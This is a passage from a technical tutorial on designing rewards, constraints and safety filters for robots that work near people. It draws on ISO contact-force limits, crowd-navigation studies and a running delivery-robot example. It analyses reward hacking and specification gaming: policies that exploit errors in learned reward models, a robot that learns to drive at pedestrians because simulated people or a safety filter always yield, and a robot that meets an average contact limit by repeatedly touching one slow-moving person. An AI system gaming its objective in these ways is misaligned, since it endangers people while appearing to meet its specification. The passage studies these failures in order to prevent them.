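The cautious planner in the lava example would also avoid the unknown squares if they were worth 5 points each. A delivery robot that avoided everything new would stop at the first unfamiliar trolley. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose using the robot's uncertainty about the reward to decide when to ask the designer, which active inverse reward design later did. This requires the designer to be available, and a robot in a corridor may need an answer within seconds.

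#### Hacking a learned reward

A policy trained on a learned reward learns to pursue whatever that reward scores highly, including behavior it scores wrongly. It is somewhat reassuring that in the RoboReward experiments, more accurate reward models led to more successful policies on three simulated tasks (a correlation of 0.83). But average accuracy can hide the error that matters. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, Robometer scored a success above a failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Such failures were a minority at first, so they hardly affected the average, but training made them more common.

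RoboReward 8B had the same weakness. Training on its scores raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. On a stacking task, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement where the researchers had predicted this.

Stopping an attempt when the model classifies it as complete doesn't solve this. In a related drawer experiment, Robometer's success test counted 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer as successes, and 73% of those that opened the right one.

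Tian and colleagues respond by training reward models on more real failures. Liang and colleagues add that the accuracy a model needs depends on its use. A rough ranking is enough for choosing among finished attempts, but training a policy on the model's score in effect searches for errors in that score. The delivery robot's designer could therefore use a reward model to choose which of the 500 trips to watch, and still take the contact penalty from the simulator's record of contacts.

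## Rewards for robots that work near people

The delivery robot's reward function subtracts the same amount for every contact, so the total penalty for the four contacts under version 3 would be the same whether all were harmless or one broke somebody's hip. Four contacts also give a learning algorithm little data, and a video may not show how hard the robot pressed.

People also react to the robot. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot and a pedestrian who each plan a path around the other and signal the other to move. A new policy therefore changes how people walk as well as how the robot drives. People differ in what they will accept from a robot, so a single penalty cannot suit everybody.

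### Limits on force and pressure

Some industrial robots already work beside people without a fence. For these robots, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification in 2016, ISO/TS 15066, with limits for 29 points on the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, lists the same limits. They distinguish clamping, where the robot traps part of the body, from free impact, where the person can move away:

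| Body region | Pressure when clamped (N/cm²) | Force when clamped (N) | Force in a free impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 110 | 65 | No value |
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | No value |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Pelvis | 210 | 180 | 360 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 260 |

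The pressure limits for body parts below the head also double in a free impact. There are no free-impact values for the head, and DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot reach a person's head.

A contact has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. A force of 100 newtons from a tool pressing on a hand is acceptable, but if the tool touches the hand only along an edge of 0.25 cm², the pressure is 400 N/cm², which is above the limit for every part of the hand. A padded surface can spread a dangerous force so widely that the pressure stays low.

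The pressure limits come from tests on 100 people that measured when pressure starts to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of these pain thresholds, so about three quarters of them were at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and aim to prevent even minor injuries. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* says that the limits for blunt contact are preliminary, and that the pressure limits apply only when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) describes proposed replacements based on pendulum impacts and pinching tests with over 100 people.

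In 2025, ISO moved the content of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* says that Part 2 of the standard now contains limits on both force and pressure. Since 7 September 2026, a manufacturer in the European Union who follows the standard can presume that its robots meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) places the contact limits in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. The annex on the distance a robot must keep from people is "normative", so it binds anyone who claims to follow the standard.

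None of these documents was written for a delivery robot in a public corridor. DGUV's guide leaves out service, household and medical robots, and ISO excludes medical uses and the healthcare of a person. Behrens and Zimmermann's data describe people of working age, because that group is the most likely to work with such robots. A designer can use the limits as a reference, but a child or a frail patient may need lower ones.

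### A penalty that depends on force

Suppose the delivery robot has a mass of 50 kilograms and runs into somebody whose back is against a wall. DGUV recommends a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre to represent the pelvis in crash measurements. If the robot is rigid and coasts into this spring, all its energy of motion goes into compressing it, and the peak force is

F = v√(mk)

where v is the speed, m the mass and k the stiffness. At 1 metre per second, the force is about 1,118 newtons, three times the short-term limit of 360. At 0.3 metres per second it is 335 newtons, just below the limit. The robot then has to stop pushing, because the limit for lasting pressure against a wall is only 180 newtons.

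Version 4 of the reward function subtracts 50 points for either collision. The designer could instead subtract 50 points multiplied by the ratio of the peak force to the limit:

| Contact | Peak force | Penalty in version 4 | Penalty based on force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing against somebody | 10 N (assumed) | 50 | 1.4 |
| Collision at 0.3 m/s | 335 N | 50 | 47 |
| Collision at 1 m/s | 1,118 N | 50 | 155 |

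The new penalty gives the robot an incentive to slow down near people even when it cannot rule out a contact. But it also creates a loophole if the designer no longer ends the trip after a light touch. The robot can then lose 1.4 points for nudging somebody aside and gain 10 for arriving, whereas waiting until the time limit earns nothing. The designer therefore needs to keep a separate penalty for touching anyone.

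The limits show where pain or injury may begin, but not how much worse it is to exceed them by a factor of three, so the designer still has to decide how steeply the penalty should rise. A force term with too little weight achieves nothing. In one such case, a simulated scratching policy pressed a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about 20 times the clamping limit for an arm.

#### Sensing and simulation

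A force-based penalty requires much more information than a contact count does. It depends on which part of the body the robot touched, over what area, and whether the person could move away. Many navigation simulators contain none of this. In the simulator that Chen, Liu and colleagues built for *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), a person is a disc with a position, a velocity and a radius, and a collision is an overlap between two discs.

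A reward function that uses contact force should take the highest value from all the simulator's smaller internal steps, because reading the force only once per action can miss the peak. If a 5-kilogram arm hits a hand, represented by a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre, the force peaks after about 13 milliseconds. At 50 actions a second, the readings would be 20 milliseconds apart. DGUV recommends measuring contact forces at least 1,000 times a second.

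The simulated body also has to be about as soft as a real one. In the formula above, doubling the stiffness raises the peak force by 41%. Behrens and Zimmermann report that nobody had tested the stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066 on people, and they warn that using those values with the new limits would give wrong results. Their measurements also show that the body resists little at first and then becomes stiffer, which a single spring cannot reproduce. DGUV is less concerned, because its force measurements changed only slightly when testers swapped the springs. A designer can check how much stiffness matters for a particular robot by repeating some simulated collisions with softer and stiffer bodies.

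The robot itself also needs touch or force sensors, because without them it cannot learn to back away when it presses against somebody.

### A reward for moving through a crowd

Most rewards for robots that move among people use distance instead of force. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd with this reward function, which they took from earlier work:

| What happens in a step | Reward |
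|---|---|
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 |
| The robot collides with a person | −0.25 |
| The nearest person is less than 0.2 metres away | −0.1 + d/2, where d is the distance in metres |
| Anything else | 0 |

The closeness penalty rises from 0 at 20 centimetres to 0.1 just before contact. Without discounting, the robot receives 1 for a successful crossing, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for standing still in an empty spot. Crossing therefore has a higher expected reward than standing still as long as fewer than 80% of attempts (1/1.25) end in a collision.

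*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (December 2025) still used the same values. It counts discomfort whenever the robot comes within 0.5 metres of somebody, but its reward has no penalty beyond 0.2 metres. A robot can therefore pass everybody at 0.3 metres, causing discomfort by this measure, without losing any reward.

*SocNavGym* (2023) argues that a penalty based only on distance ignores the social situation, and proposes a function learned from people's opinions of whole scenes. *EmoBipedNav* (2025) instead varies the distance with the pedestrian's mood, using 0.2 metres for a happy person, 0.35 for a neutral one and 0.5 for one in a negative mood. This requires the robot to judge people's moods correctly.

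#### Paying for changes in closeness

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, give each person a field that is strongest close to the body and fades over several metres. It follows the zones of personal space described by the anthropologist Edward Hall. The fields around the robot combine into an intrusion score C between 0 and 1. Arriving earns 10 points and a collision costs 10. At every other step, the robot receives its progress towards the goal in metres plus

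−15 × (C now − C one step earlier)

They tested this term on two kinds of neural network, with 15 simulated people. Here are the results in a corridor, including a rival term that penalises approaching people fast:

| Network | Term for people | Reached the goal | Collided | Average closest distance | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph | None | 72% | 27% | 0.16 m | 15.4 m |
| AttnGraph | Approach speed | 59% | 37% | 0.35 m | 15.2 m |
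| AttnGraph | Personal space | 74% | 23% | 0.67 m | 16.2 m |
| MultiSoc | None | 60% | 38% | 0.19 m | 14.6 m |
| MultiSoc | Approach speed | 77% | 19% | 0.61 m | 16.6 m |
| MultiSoc | Personal space | 80% | 20% | 0.71 m | 16.2 m |

The personal-space term kept the robot farther from people with both networks. The approach-speed term halved collisions with one network but increased them with the other, so a designer cannot assume that such a term will work equally well with a different network. Even the best policies collided on about one trip in five. The distances come only from successful trips, so they overstate how far the robot stayed from people overall.

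The new term's effect also depends on the discount factor, γ. The term is potential-based shaping, except at the end of a trip, so without discounting the robot could move close to somebody and away again with no net penalty. Soualhi and colleagues train with γ = 0.99 but, like Jeon and colleagues, leave γ out of the term, which creates a lasting penalty of 0.15 × C at each step. With γ = 0.999, that penalty would be only 0.015 × C. A designer who raised γ to help the robot plan further ahead would therefore also weaken the penalty for entering people's personal space.

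### Freezing and detours

Chen and colleagues describe the "freezing robot problem", which first appeared in robots that predict where people will go and then plan a path around them. In a dense crowd, the predictions soon cover all the available space, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops.

A reward function can cause the same behaviour in a robot that learns. Suppose a robot using Chen and colleagues' reward has to spend ten steps 10 centimetres from people to reach its goal. It loses 0.05 points per step, or 0.5 in total, and gains 1 point for arriving, so it makes the trip. If the designer triples the closeness penalty, the robot loses 1.5 points on the way and does better by standing still in an empty spot.

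A smaller increase may make the robot take a detour instead. When *EmoBipedNav* used a larger penalty of −0.6 for entering people's discomfort zones, the robot entered them less often but took longer to arrive. *EmoBipedNav* eventually tuned the weights by trial and error. Soualhi and colleagues found that too much weight on personal space lowered the success rate, because the robot avoided gaps it could have used. Even at their chosen weight, MultiSoc's average trip through the corridor took 14.5 seconds, compared with 12.4 without the personal-space term. The simulation cannot show whether people value the extra room enough to justify the longer trip.

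When a robot moves badly around people, the reward is not always the cause. Chen and colleagues trained several networks on the same reward. In one example scene, a network called CADRL passed people aggressively, while another, LSTM-RL, slowed down sharply for about four seconds. Their own network found a clear route through the middle. A designer who saw only the slow robot might have reduced the penalty for getting close to people, even though the network caused the slowdown.

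### Simulated people who always give way

Chen and colleagues and Soualhi and colleagues both simulated pedestrians with ORCA, a method in which each agent chooses a velocity on the assumption that the others are also avoiding collisions. A robot that trains among such pedestrians may come to rely on their cooperation.

Chen and colleagues show how dangerous this assumption can be. They also controlled the robot with ORCA, which is a hand-designed planner, not a learned policy. The robot had no collisions when the simulated people could see it, but it collided in 57% of 500 tests when it was invisible to them.

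A learned policy has the same incentive to rely on people, as the returns of the delivery robot show. Under version 4, arriving earns 10 points, a contact costs 50 and waiting until the time limit earns 0. Suppose the robot can either wait behind a group or drive straight at it:

| Share of groups that step aside in time | Average return for driving at the group | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 | Driving at the group |
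| 83% | About 0 | Neither |
| 70% | 7 − 15 = −8 | Waiting |

If simulated groups nearly always move aside and real ones do so 70% of the time, the robot will learn to drive at people. Its return in simulation will be high, and the loophole test will show that it is following its reward. A higher contact penalty would not help if the simulated people always moved, because the robot would never incur it.

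The designer should vary how the simulated people behave, so that some fail to notice the robot, some stop without warning and some turn back. The designer can also test a finished policy with Chen and colleagues' invisible robot, which the simulated people don't react to. A sharp rise in collisions would show that the policy depends on people giving way. But a robot trained only among people who ignore it never learns that a person may let it through, and it may become too timid.

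A robot trained with more varied simulated pedestrians has still not trained with real people. Gu and colleagues note that policies trained with copies of themselves do poorly with human partners. A method that trains policies with a wider range of artificial partners was meant to solve this, but its developers had tested it only in a virtual game.

### Meeting a real robot in a hallway

In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot with 42 people in a mock-up of a residential hallway. The results show what a reward function might need to measure, but not how well learning works, because the robot follows hand-designed rules.

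The robot was 65 centimetres wide and moved at 0.4 metres per second. Participants walked towards it and then rated it on seven-point scales. In three versions, it drove along the left side of the hallway and reacted only at short range, by steering around the person, stopping or slowing down. In the fourth, it drove down the middle and moved to the left when the person was still 8 metres away.

The early move scored 5.15 for safety, 5.49 for smoothness and 5.43 for politeness. People rated it significantly safer and smoother than all three alternatives. They also found it more polite than steering around them or slowing down, but not significantly more polite than stopping. It did not help them get through the hallway faster.

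The early reaction may not account for all of the improvement. In the fourth version, the robot also drove 20 centimetres closer to the wall, which gave people more room. The study did not test an early move that left the same amount of space as the other versions.

At a blind corner, where the robot could not see people from afar, participants had no clear favourite. Some liked to see the robot react to them, while one said, "I kind of prefer no change". A pilot study had also shown that reacting earlier is not always better. Its ten participants found a reaction at 6 metres uncomfortably late, but some found one at 10 metres confusing.

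These distances are far beyond the 0.2 metres in Chen and colleagues' reward, which is the same for an early move and a late swerve if the robot never comes closer than that. Soualhi and colleagues' simulated robot detects people only within 5 metres, so it could not learn to react at 8 metres whatever its reward. A designer who wants such an early reaction has to give the robot a longer detection range, and could then add a penalty for the sideways movement a person has to make to get past.

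### Measured safety and perceived safety

A robot can be safe without seeming so, and the reverse. Linard, in *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, a set of lecture slides, separates three meanings of safety. For the delivery robot, they could lead to these measurements:

| Kind of safety | Meaning | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What happens in real use | Contacts and injuries per 10,000 trips |
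| Normative | Whether the design follows standards and good practice | Peak force compared with the limit |
| Perceived | How much risk people feel | Ratings after an encounter |

Researchers can measure perceived safety with questionnaires, but Linard warns that what people say does not always match what they do. Researchers can also observe people's behaviour, such as whether they look uncomfortable or how much distance they keep from the robot. That distance can suggest how far the robot should stay from people, though the distance depends on the type of robot and its task.

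Good ratings are not a substitute for a low accident rate. Linard also discusses overtrust, where people trust a machine more than it deserves. If the delivery robot were rewarded for making people feel safe, it might encourage them to come so close that it couldn't brake in time.

#### The viewpoint of the person rating

Designers usually watch a navigation policy from above, as dots on a map. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested in virtual reality whether this view gives the right impression. They showed 24 people two robot paths through a group of pedestrians, one from a learned policy and one from a conventional planner. Participants saw each path from above and from the positions of the nearest and farthest pedestrians, who were 0.95 and 2.53 metres from the robot.

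People found the same robot's paths significantly more disturbing when viewed from close up than from above (p = 0.036) or from farther away (p = 0.008). Disturbance ratings from above were almost the same as those from the distant pedestrian's view, so a designer who watches from above may miss the discomfort of the person the robot passes most closely.

The researchers also had the robot nod its head at the participant while following the learned path. Participants rated it as more sociable when it nodded, but not significantly less disturbing. The robot slowed to 60% of its speed while nodding, which could explain part of the effect. A reward based only on sociability ratings might therefore teach a robot to nod at people without giving them more room.

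How people experience the robot matters for any reward learned from their judgements. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) showed people two-dimensional animations of real robot runs and asked for ratings, using animations to focus their attention on speed and distance. In *RESONATE* (2026), 30 people rated navigation methods after meeting the robot themselves. The second approach takes more work, but its ratings reflect the experience of meeting the robot, which an animation leaves out.

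#### Whose comfort counts

In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway. They believed it was driving itself, although an operator controlled it. Their average comfort did not rise and the spread between people stayed fairly stable, so repeated meetings did not make everybody comfortable with the same behaviour, at least over five trials.

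An average can hide these differences. Suppose nine people rate a fast pass 6 out of 7 and one person, who walks with a stick, rates it 1. The average is 5.5, so if everybody rates a slower pass 5, a reward based on the average is higher for the fast one. The designer could add a penalty for the lowest ratings or make the robot slow down for everyone.

The people in these studies are also a narrow group. Participants in *RESONATE* were 20 to 40 years old, and 76% were men. Those in Agrawal and colleagues' study averaged 27 years old. Shiba and colleagues tested employees of their own company and recommend that future studies include children, older people and people with disabilities. A reward fitted to the existing ratings would mostly reflect the comfort of healthy adults, many of whom are already familiar with robots.

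### Care and handover tasks

Unlike a pedestrian, a patient in bed often cannot move away from a robot, so the clamping limits, which are half the free-impact limits, are the better reference for contact. The robot also has to touch the patient to do its job, so penalizing every contact would teach it to avoid the task. The reward has to distinguish useful contact from harmful contact.

Even handing over a cup of water is hard to specify. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, points out that a robot rewarded for bringing the cup to a person may drop it instead of handing it over smoothly, or spill water on nearby electronics. A careful person would move the electronics first, but a reward for delivering the cup gives the robot no reason to move them.

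Suppose the robot earns 10 points as soon as the cup touches the person's hand. It can collect them by letting go at that moment, whether or not the person has a grip. The designer could pay the 10 points only if the person is still holding the cup upright two seconds after the robot lets go. This removes the incentive to drop the cup, but several outcomes still need terms of their own:

- **Spilled water:** a penalty for each millilitre lost, because a cup can arrive upright and half empty.
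- **Force on the hand:** a penalty that rises towards the clamping limit, because a robot that releases too late makes the person pull.
- **Reach:** a penalty for how far the person has to stretch or lean, which may matter more to a patient than a few seconds' delay.

The simulated person matters as much for this reward as simulated pedestrians do for navigation. If the simulated hand always closes at the right moment, the robot can let go on a fixed schedule and never learn to check for a grip. The penalty for dropping a cup would then have no effect in training, and the fault would appear only with a real person who was slow or whose hand shook.

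Gu and colleagues found that research on learned collaboration had done little to test for such problems. Some learned handover policies worked poorly when the handover position was new. In one packaging task, the researchers used a highly engineered reward and did not test the policy on a real robot or with people outside the training data. A designer of a care robot should keep some people out of training, have them judge the finished policy, and record the force on their hands alongside their ratings.

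## Stating safety as a penalty, a constraint or a separate check

A robot that hands somebody a cup of water should not spill it or hurt the person's hand. It should also avoid blocking the call button, soaking the papers on the table and startling a visitor. Nobody can list every such requirement, and the reward function gives no weight to the ones left out.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and it may not be feasible to penalise every possible disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that writing out all these penalties is laborious and the resulting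 list is brittle.

### Penalties for side effects

One response is to penalise change in general. People have usually arranged a room to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write such penalties in a common form:

reward = task reward − k × d(state, baseline)

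The baseline is the state the surroundings would be in under some harmless default behaviour, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and k sets how much the difference matters. Each of the usual baselines has a fault:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | The robot also loses reward for changes that other people make, so it gains by preventing them |
| The state if the robot had never acted | A robot earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts it back, because the vase would otherwise have fallen |
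| The state if the robot had done nothing in the latest step | A robot opens the front door to go shopping and pays once for the vase that the wind may knock over, so it gains nothing by closing the door |

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the last of these, partly because doing nothing then never incurs a penalty. But doing nothing can be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if its controller stops acting.

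The penalty can also stop the robot from acting at all. Where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, almost any movement takes the state far from the baseline. A delivery robot would have this problem in a busy corridor, because it changes the position of everybody who steps around it. A large k keeps the robot still, while a k small enough to let it drive may make the penalty too weak to prevent real damage. To avoid this, d would have to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, which brings back much of the original problem.

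Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot penalised for its ability to cause change could gain by destroying a vase, because it would then no longer have the option of breaking it later. Knox and colleagues warn that penalties on impact have some of the same potential problems as reward shaping. Such penalties may cover some outcomes the designer forgot, but a known harm, such as touching a person, needs its own rule.

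### A fixed penalty and the robot that stands still

Under version 2 of the delivery robot's reward, accepting one contact in 10,000 trips required a penalty of about 200,000 points. Suppose the designer trains a new policy with that penalty, and early in training the robot touches somebody on one trip in ten. The average return of a trip is then

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (5 − 200,000) ≈ −19,980

Standing still scores 0, so the robot learns to stand still. Under version 4, which takes back the progress points at the end of every trip, driving would score about −19,990 and the robot would still learn to stand still. The reward function correctly ranks standing still above driving for a robot this clumsy, but a robot that never drives gets no practice at avoiding people.

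*RLVP* (2026) calls a more extreme version of this the inaction trap. In its experiments, task success fell to zero in every run where the policy was trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome. The delivery robot does get a reward for arriving, but 20 points make little difference next to 200,000. *RLVP* also recommends rewarding the correct alternative, because a penalty shows the policy only what to avoid. Learning was slower and less stable without that reward.

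As a remedy, Knox and colleagues suggest a training penalty that grows towards the true one. Here it could start at 50. The designer would raise it only when the contact rate was low enough for driving to remain worthwhile, so the penalty would stay below 185 until the contact rate fell under 10%, and below 1,985 until the rate fell under 1%.

Experiments with legged robots support the gradual approach. *CaT* (2024) enforces limits on quantities such as motor torque by giving each violation a chance of ending the attempt, with a higher chance for larger violations. When it enforced every limit strictly from the start, learning failed completely. *SoloParkour* (2024) uses the same method but, for some limits, raises the maximum chance of ending an attempt during training, so that the robot can discover agile movements first.

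The last increases in the penalty are the hardest for the delivery robot. At a penalty of 200,000, the robot must touch somebody on fewer than one trip in 10,000, or it will learn to stand still after all. If the algorithm updates the policy after every 1,000 trips, about nine in ten of those batches will include no contact, so the algorithm will have few examples of contact to learn from.

A larger collision penalty does not reliably make a robot keep its distance. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a policy had to steer a robot past pillars. Raising the penalty to 25 and 50 times the original, with ten training runs for each, widened the gap between the robot and the pillars only partially and unreliably. Adding a reward term that treats the pillars as repelling the robot produced a margin in every run. This makes sense because a collision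 penalty gives the same return whether the robot misses a pillar by a millimetre or a metre.

### A limit on the contact rate

A constraint replaces the price of a contact with a limit on how often contacts happen. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, use the standard definition, which for whole attempts without discounting is:

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

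G is the return, C is the cost of an attempt (such as the number of contacts), and d is the limit. The policy must stay within the limit no matter how much reward it could gain by exceeding it.

A common way to solve this problem uses a multiplier, λ, which works like a contact penalty that adjusts itself. The robot trains to maximise G − λC, and after each round of attempts the program updates the multiplier:

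λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost measured in that round, and η sets how fast λ changes. With d = 0.01 and η = 100, a measured cost of 0.10 raises λ by 9, and a cost of 0.005 lowers it by 0.5.

Suppose the designer replaces the fixed contact penalty in version 4 with λ. Groups block the corridor on about a third of trips, and squeezing past them leads to contact 30% of the time. Squeezing past earns 7 − 0.3λ on average and waiting earns 0, so squeezing past is worthwhile while λ is below about 23.3. If λ starts at 0 and contacts average 0.10 per trip, λ reaches 27 after three rounds and the robot learns to wait. Contacts then fall to 0.005 per trip, and over the next eight rounds λ drops to 23, so squeezing past becomes worthwhile again.

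Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, describe this as a general weakness: the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the cost tends to swing around the limit. Their method adds a penalty on the square of any excess over the limit and also adjusts λ according to whether the cost is rising or falling. They report more successes and a lower peak contact force in a gear-assembly task on a real robot.

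Because λ starts at zero, this method raises the penalty gradually without a schedule, but the robot can still get stuck standing still. Suppose the limit is one contact in 10,000 trips (d = 0.0001) and the robot keeps touching somebody on one trip in ten. After ten rounds, λ is about 100 and standing still is the better choice. The cost is then 0, so λ falls by only 0.01 per round, and driving would not become worthwhile again for about 1,000 rounds.

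### Constraints and tuned penalties on robots

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) compared constraints with penalties on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They aimed for smooth movement, not safe contact with people. Their method, DeCap, limits the speed, acceleration and torque of the joints and how fast the policy's commands change. The limits are much tighter for the arms than for the legs and waist, which have to react to uneven ground. When a quantity reaches 70% of its limit, the attempt may end early, and the robot then loses the remaining reward. This becomes more likely as the quantity gets closer to the limit.

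They compared DeCap with a policy trained on smoothness penalties and with another constraint method, CaT, using the same walking paths and three runs each:

| Method | Change in arm commands (rad/s) | Arm acceleration (rad/s²) | Leg and waist acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalties | 0.25 | 3.82 | 11.37 |
| CaT, the same limits for the whole body | 0.27 | 3.77 | 11.20 |
| DeCap, separate limits | 0.10 | 1.75 | 10.72 |

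DeCap moved the arms much more smoothly and completed every run with a 1.2-kilogram weight in one hand, whereas an operator had to intervene to keep the robot stable under the penalty-trained policy. But CaT, which also uses constraints, did no better than the penalties. In this test, CaT applied the looser leg limits to the arms as well, so DeCap's tighter arm limits may explain most of its advantage. Panchal and colleagues did not test penalties with a separate penalty weight for the arms.

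Constraints may help more by reducing design effort than by improving performance. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot to trot, starting from a policy that made it slip, use the wrong gait and touch the ground or itself with parts other than its feet. Correcting these faults with penalties took nine rounds of training. They had to raise the penalty for body contact from 1 to 10,000, and a slipping penalty of 10,000 made the robot worse at its task, so they reduced it to 1,000. With constraints, the first limit they tried for each fault worked, so three rounds were enough. Kim and colleagues were demonstrating their own method, and better first guesses for the penalties would have narrowed the gap.

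A limit also has a physical unit, which makes it easier to reuse. Kim and colleagues tuned constraints and penalties for one four-legged robot, then used almost the same settings to train a simulated ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. With constraints, the ANYmal C followed commands about as well as the first robot, but with penalties it followed them poorly. In about 25 minutes of recorded outdoor walking, the first robot's joints were outside their allowed angles 0.7% of the time, against a limit of 2.5%.

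*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, however, reports an experiment in which a well-chosen fixed penalty prevented violations better than a multiplier method called PDO. A simulated 60-kilogram robot had to learn to walk without tilting by more than about 10 degrees. With the fixed penalty, it exceeded this limit on three of 25,000 training steps. With PDO, it tilted by up to about 20 degrees, and the estimated probability of a violation was 0.02. PDO may have done worse because λ needs several updates to become large enough.

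The method proposed in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* avoids this delay by recalculating the weights at every step. If tilt in one direction is the only concern, the weight on speed is

1 − (estimated tilt / limit)²

At half the limit, the speed term keeps 75% of its weight, and at the limit it has none. The robot exceeded the limit on one of 50,000 steps and reached 0.6 metres per second, compared with about 0.3 with the fixed penalty. The researchers had found that penalty by searching over many settings, a search that constraints are meant to avoid. Violations during training matter much less in a simulator than on a real robot.

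### What an average limit still allows

With d = 0.01, the delivery robot may touch somebody on one trip in a hundred, and it has no incentive to go below that rate if policies with more contacts earn more reward. In the corridor with blocked trips, waiting behind every group gives a contact rate of 0.005. The robot can use the remaining 0.005 by squeezing past about one group in twenty. This is the best policy under the constraint, even though each attempt has a 30% risk of contact.

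The robot may also keep touching the same people. If somebody who walks with a stick is in the corridor on 1% of trips, the robot could touch that person every time, touch nobody else and still meet the limit. The designer can set a separate limit for encounters with people who move slowly, if the simulator includes them and the robot can recognise them. As with the penalty, the quantity being limited should also depend on force.

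The unit of time used to state a limit also matters. Kim and colleagues limit contact between the robot's body and the ground to 2.5% of time steps. Their robot acts 100 times a second, so the limit allows an average of 2.5 steps with contact every second, although the trained robots stayed well below it. They chose a small positive limit because zero is hard to satisfy when the policy and its surroundings involve chance.

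Many algorithms also discount costs the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.99, a contact 35 seconds into the delivery robot's trip would count as only 0.03 of a contact. The robot could then appear to meet the limit by making contact late in the trip. The designer should also check the undiscounted number of contacts.

### A filter that overrides the policy

A safety filter is a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. Gu and colleagues describe three designs. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, and projection changes the unsafe action to a nearby safe one. If the delivery robot's policy commands a speed of 1 metre per second towards somebody, a replacement filter might stop the robot, while a projection filter might slow it to a safe speed.

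The filter has to predict what each action will lead to. Suppose the delivery robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.6 metres and 1.1 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 1.65 metres in that time, so the filter must start braking when the person is 2.25 metres away:

| What the filter assumes | Distance at which it must brake |
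|---|---|
| The person stands still | 0.6 m |
| The person walks towards the robot | 2.25 m |
| The person walks towards the robot, and a wet floor halves the braking | 4.25 m |

A filter based on the first row would brake the robot too late for somebody who keeps walking. One based on the last row would stop the robot constantly in a busy corridor. Somebody may still walk into the robot even if the filter is correct, and the filter guarantees only that the robot will be stationary when that happens.

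Gu and colleagues note similar requirements in published methods. One method can guarantee safety during learning but needs an accurate model of the robot or a controller that follows commands perfectly. Another, based on formal verification, can allow unsafe actions if its model is wrong. Some methods need a set of states already known to be safe. A person can act as the filter instead, but complex tasks would require too much labour.

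The filter also needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping usually works for a wheeled robot in a corridor, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall on somebody.

#### What the policy learns from the filter

If the filter is active during training, it changes what the policy learns. Suppose the policy drives the robot straight at people and the filter always brakes in time. The robot never touches anyone, so it never receives the contact penalty, and the penalty does not discourage the unsafe actions. If somebody later switches the filter off, or its sensor fails, the robot will hit people.

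The filter can also make the robot more aggressive. Under version 4, the robot waits behind a group that steps aside only 70% of the time, because driving at the group would lose 8 points on average. A perfect filter stops the robot before it touches anyone who stays put, so driving at the group earns 7 points on average, while waiting earns 0. The robot therefore learns to drive at people until they move or the filter stops it.

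The designer can subtract a small amount from the reward each time the filter intervenes, so that the policy learns to act safely by itself. If this penalty is too large, the robot may stand still again. It also helps to record how often the filter intervenes, and to count the contacts when the finished policy runs in simulation without the filter.

### Choosing among the three

| | Penalty | Constraint | Filter |
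|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | How bad a contact is compared with a late parcel | What contact rate is acceptable | Which states are unsafe, and how the robot and people move |
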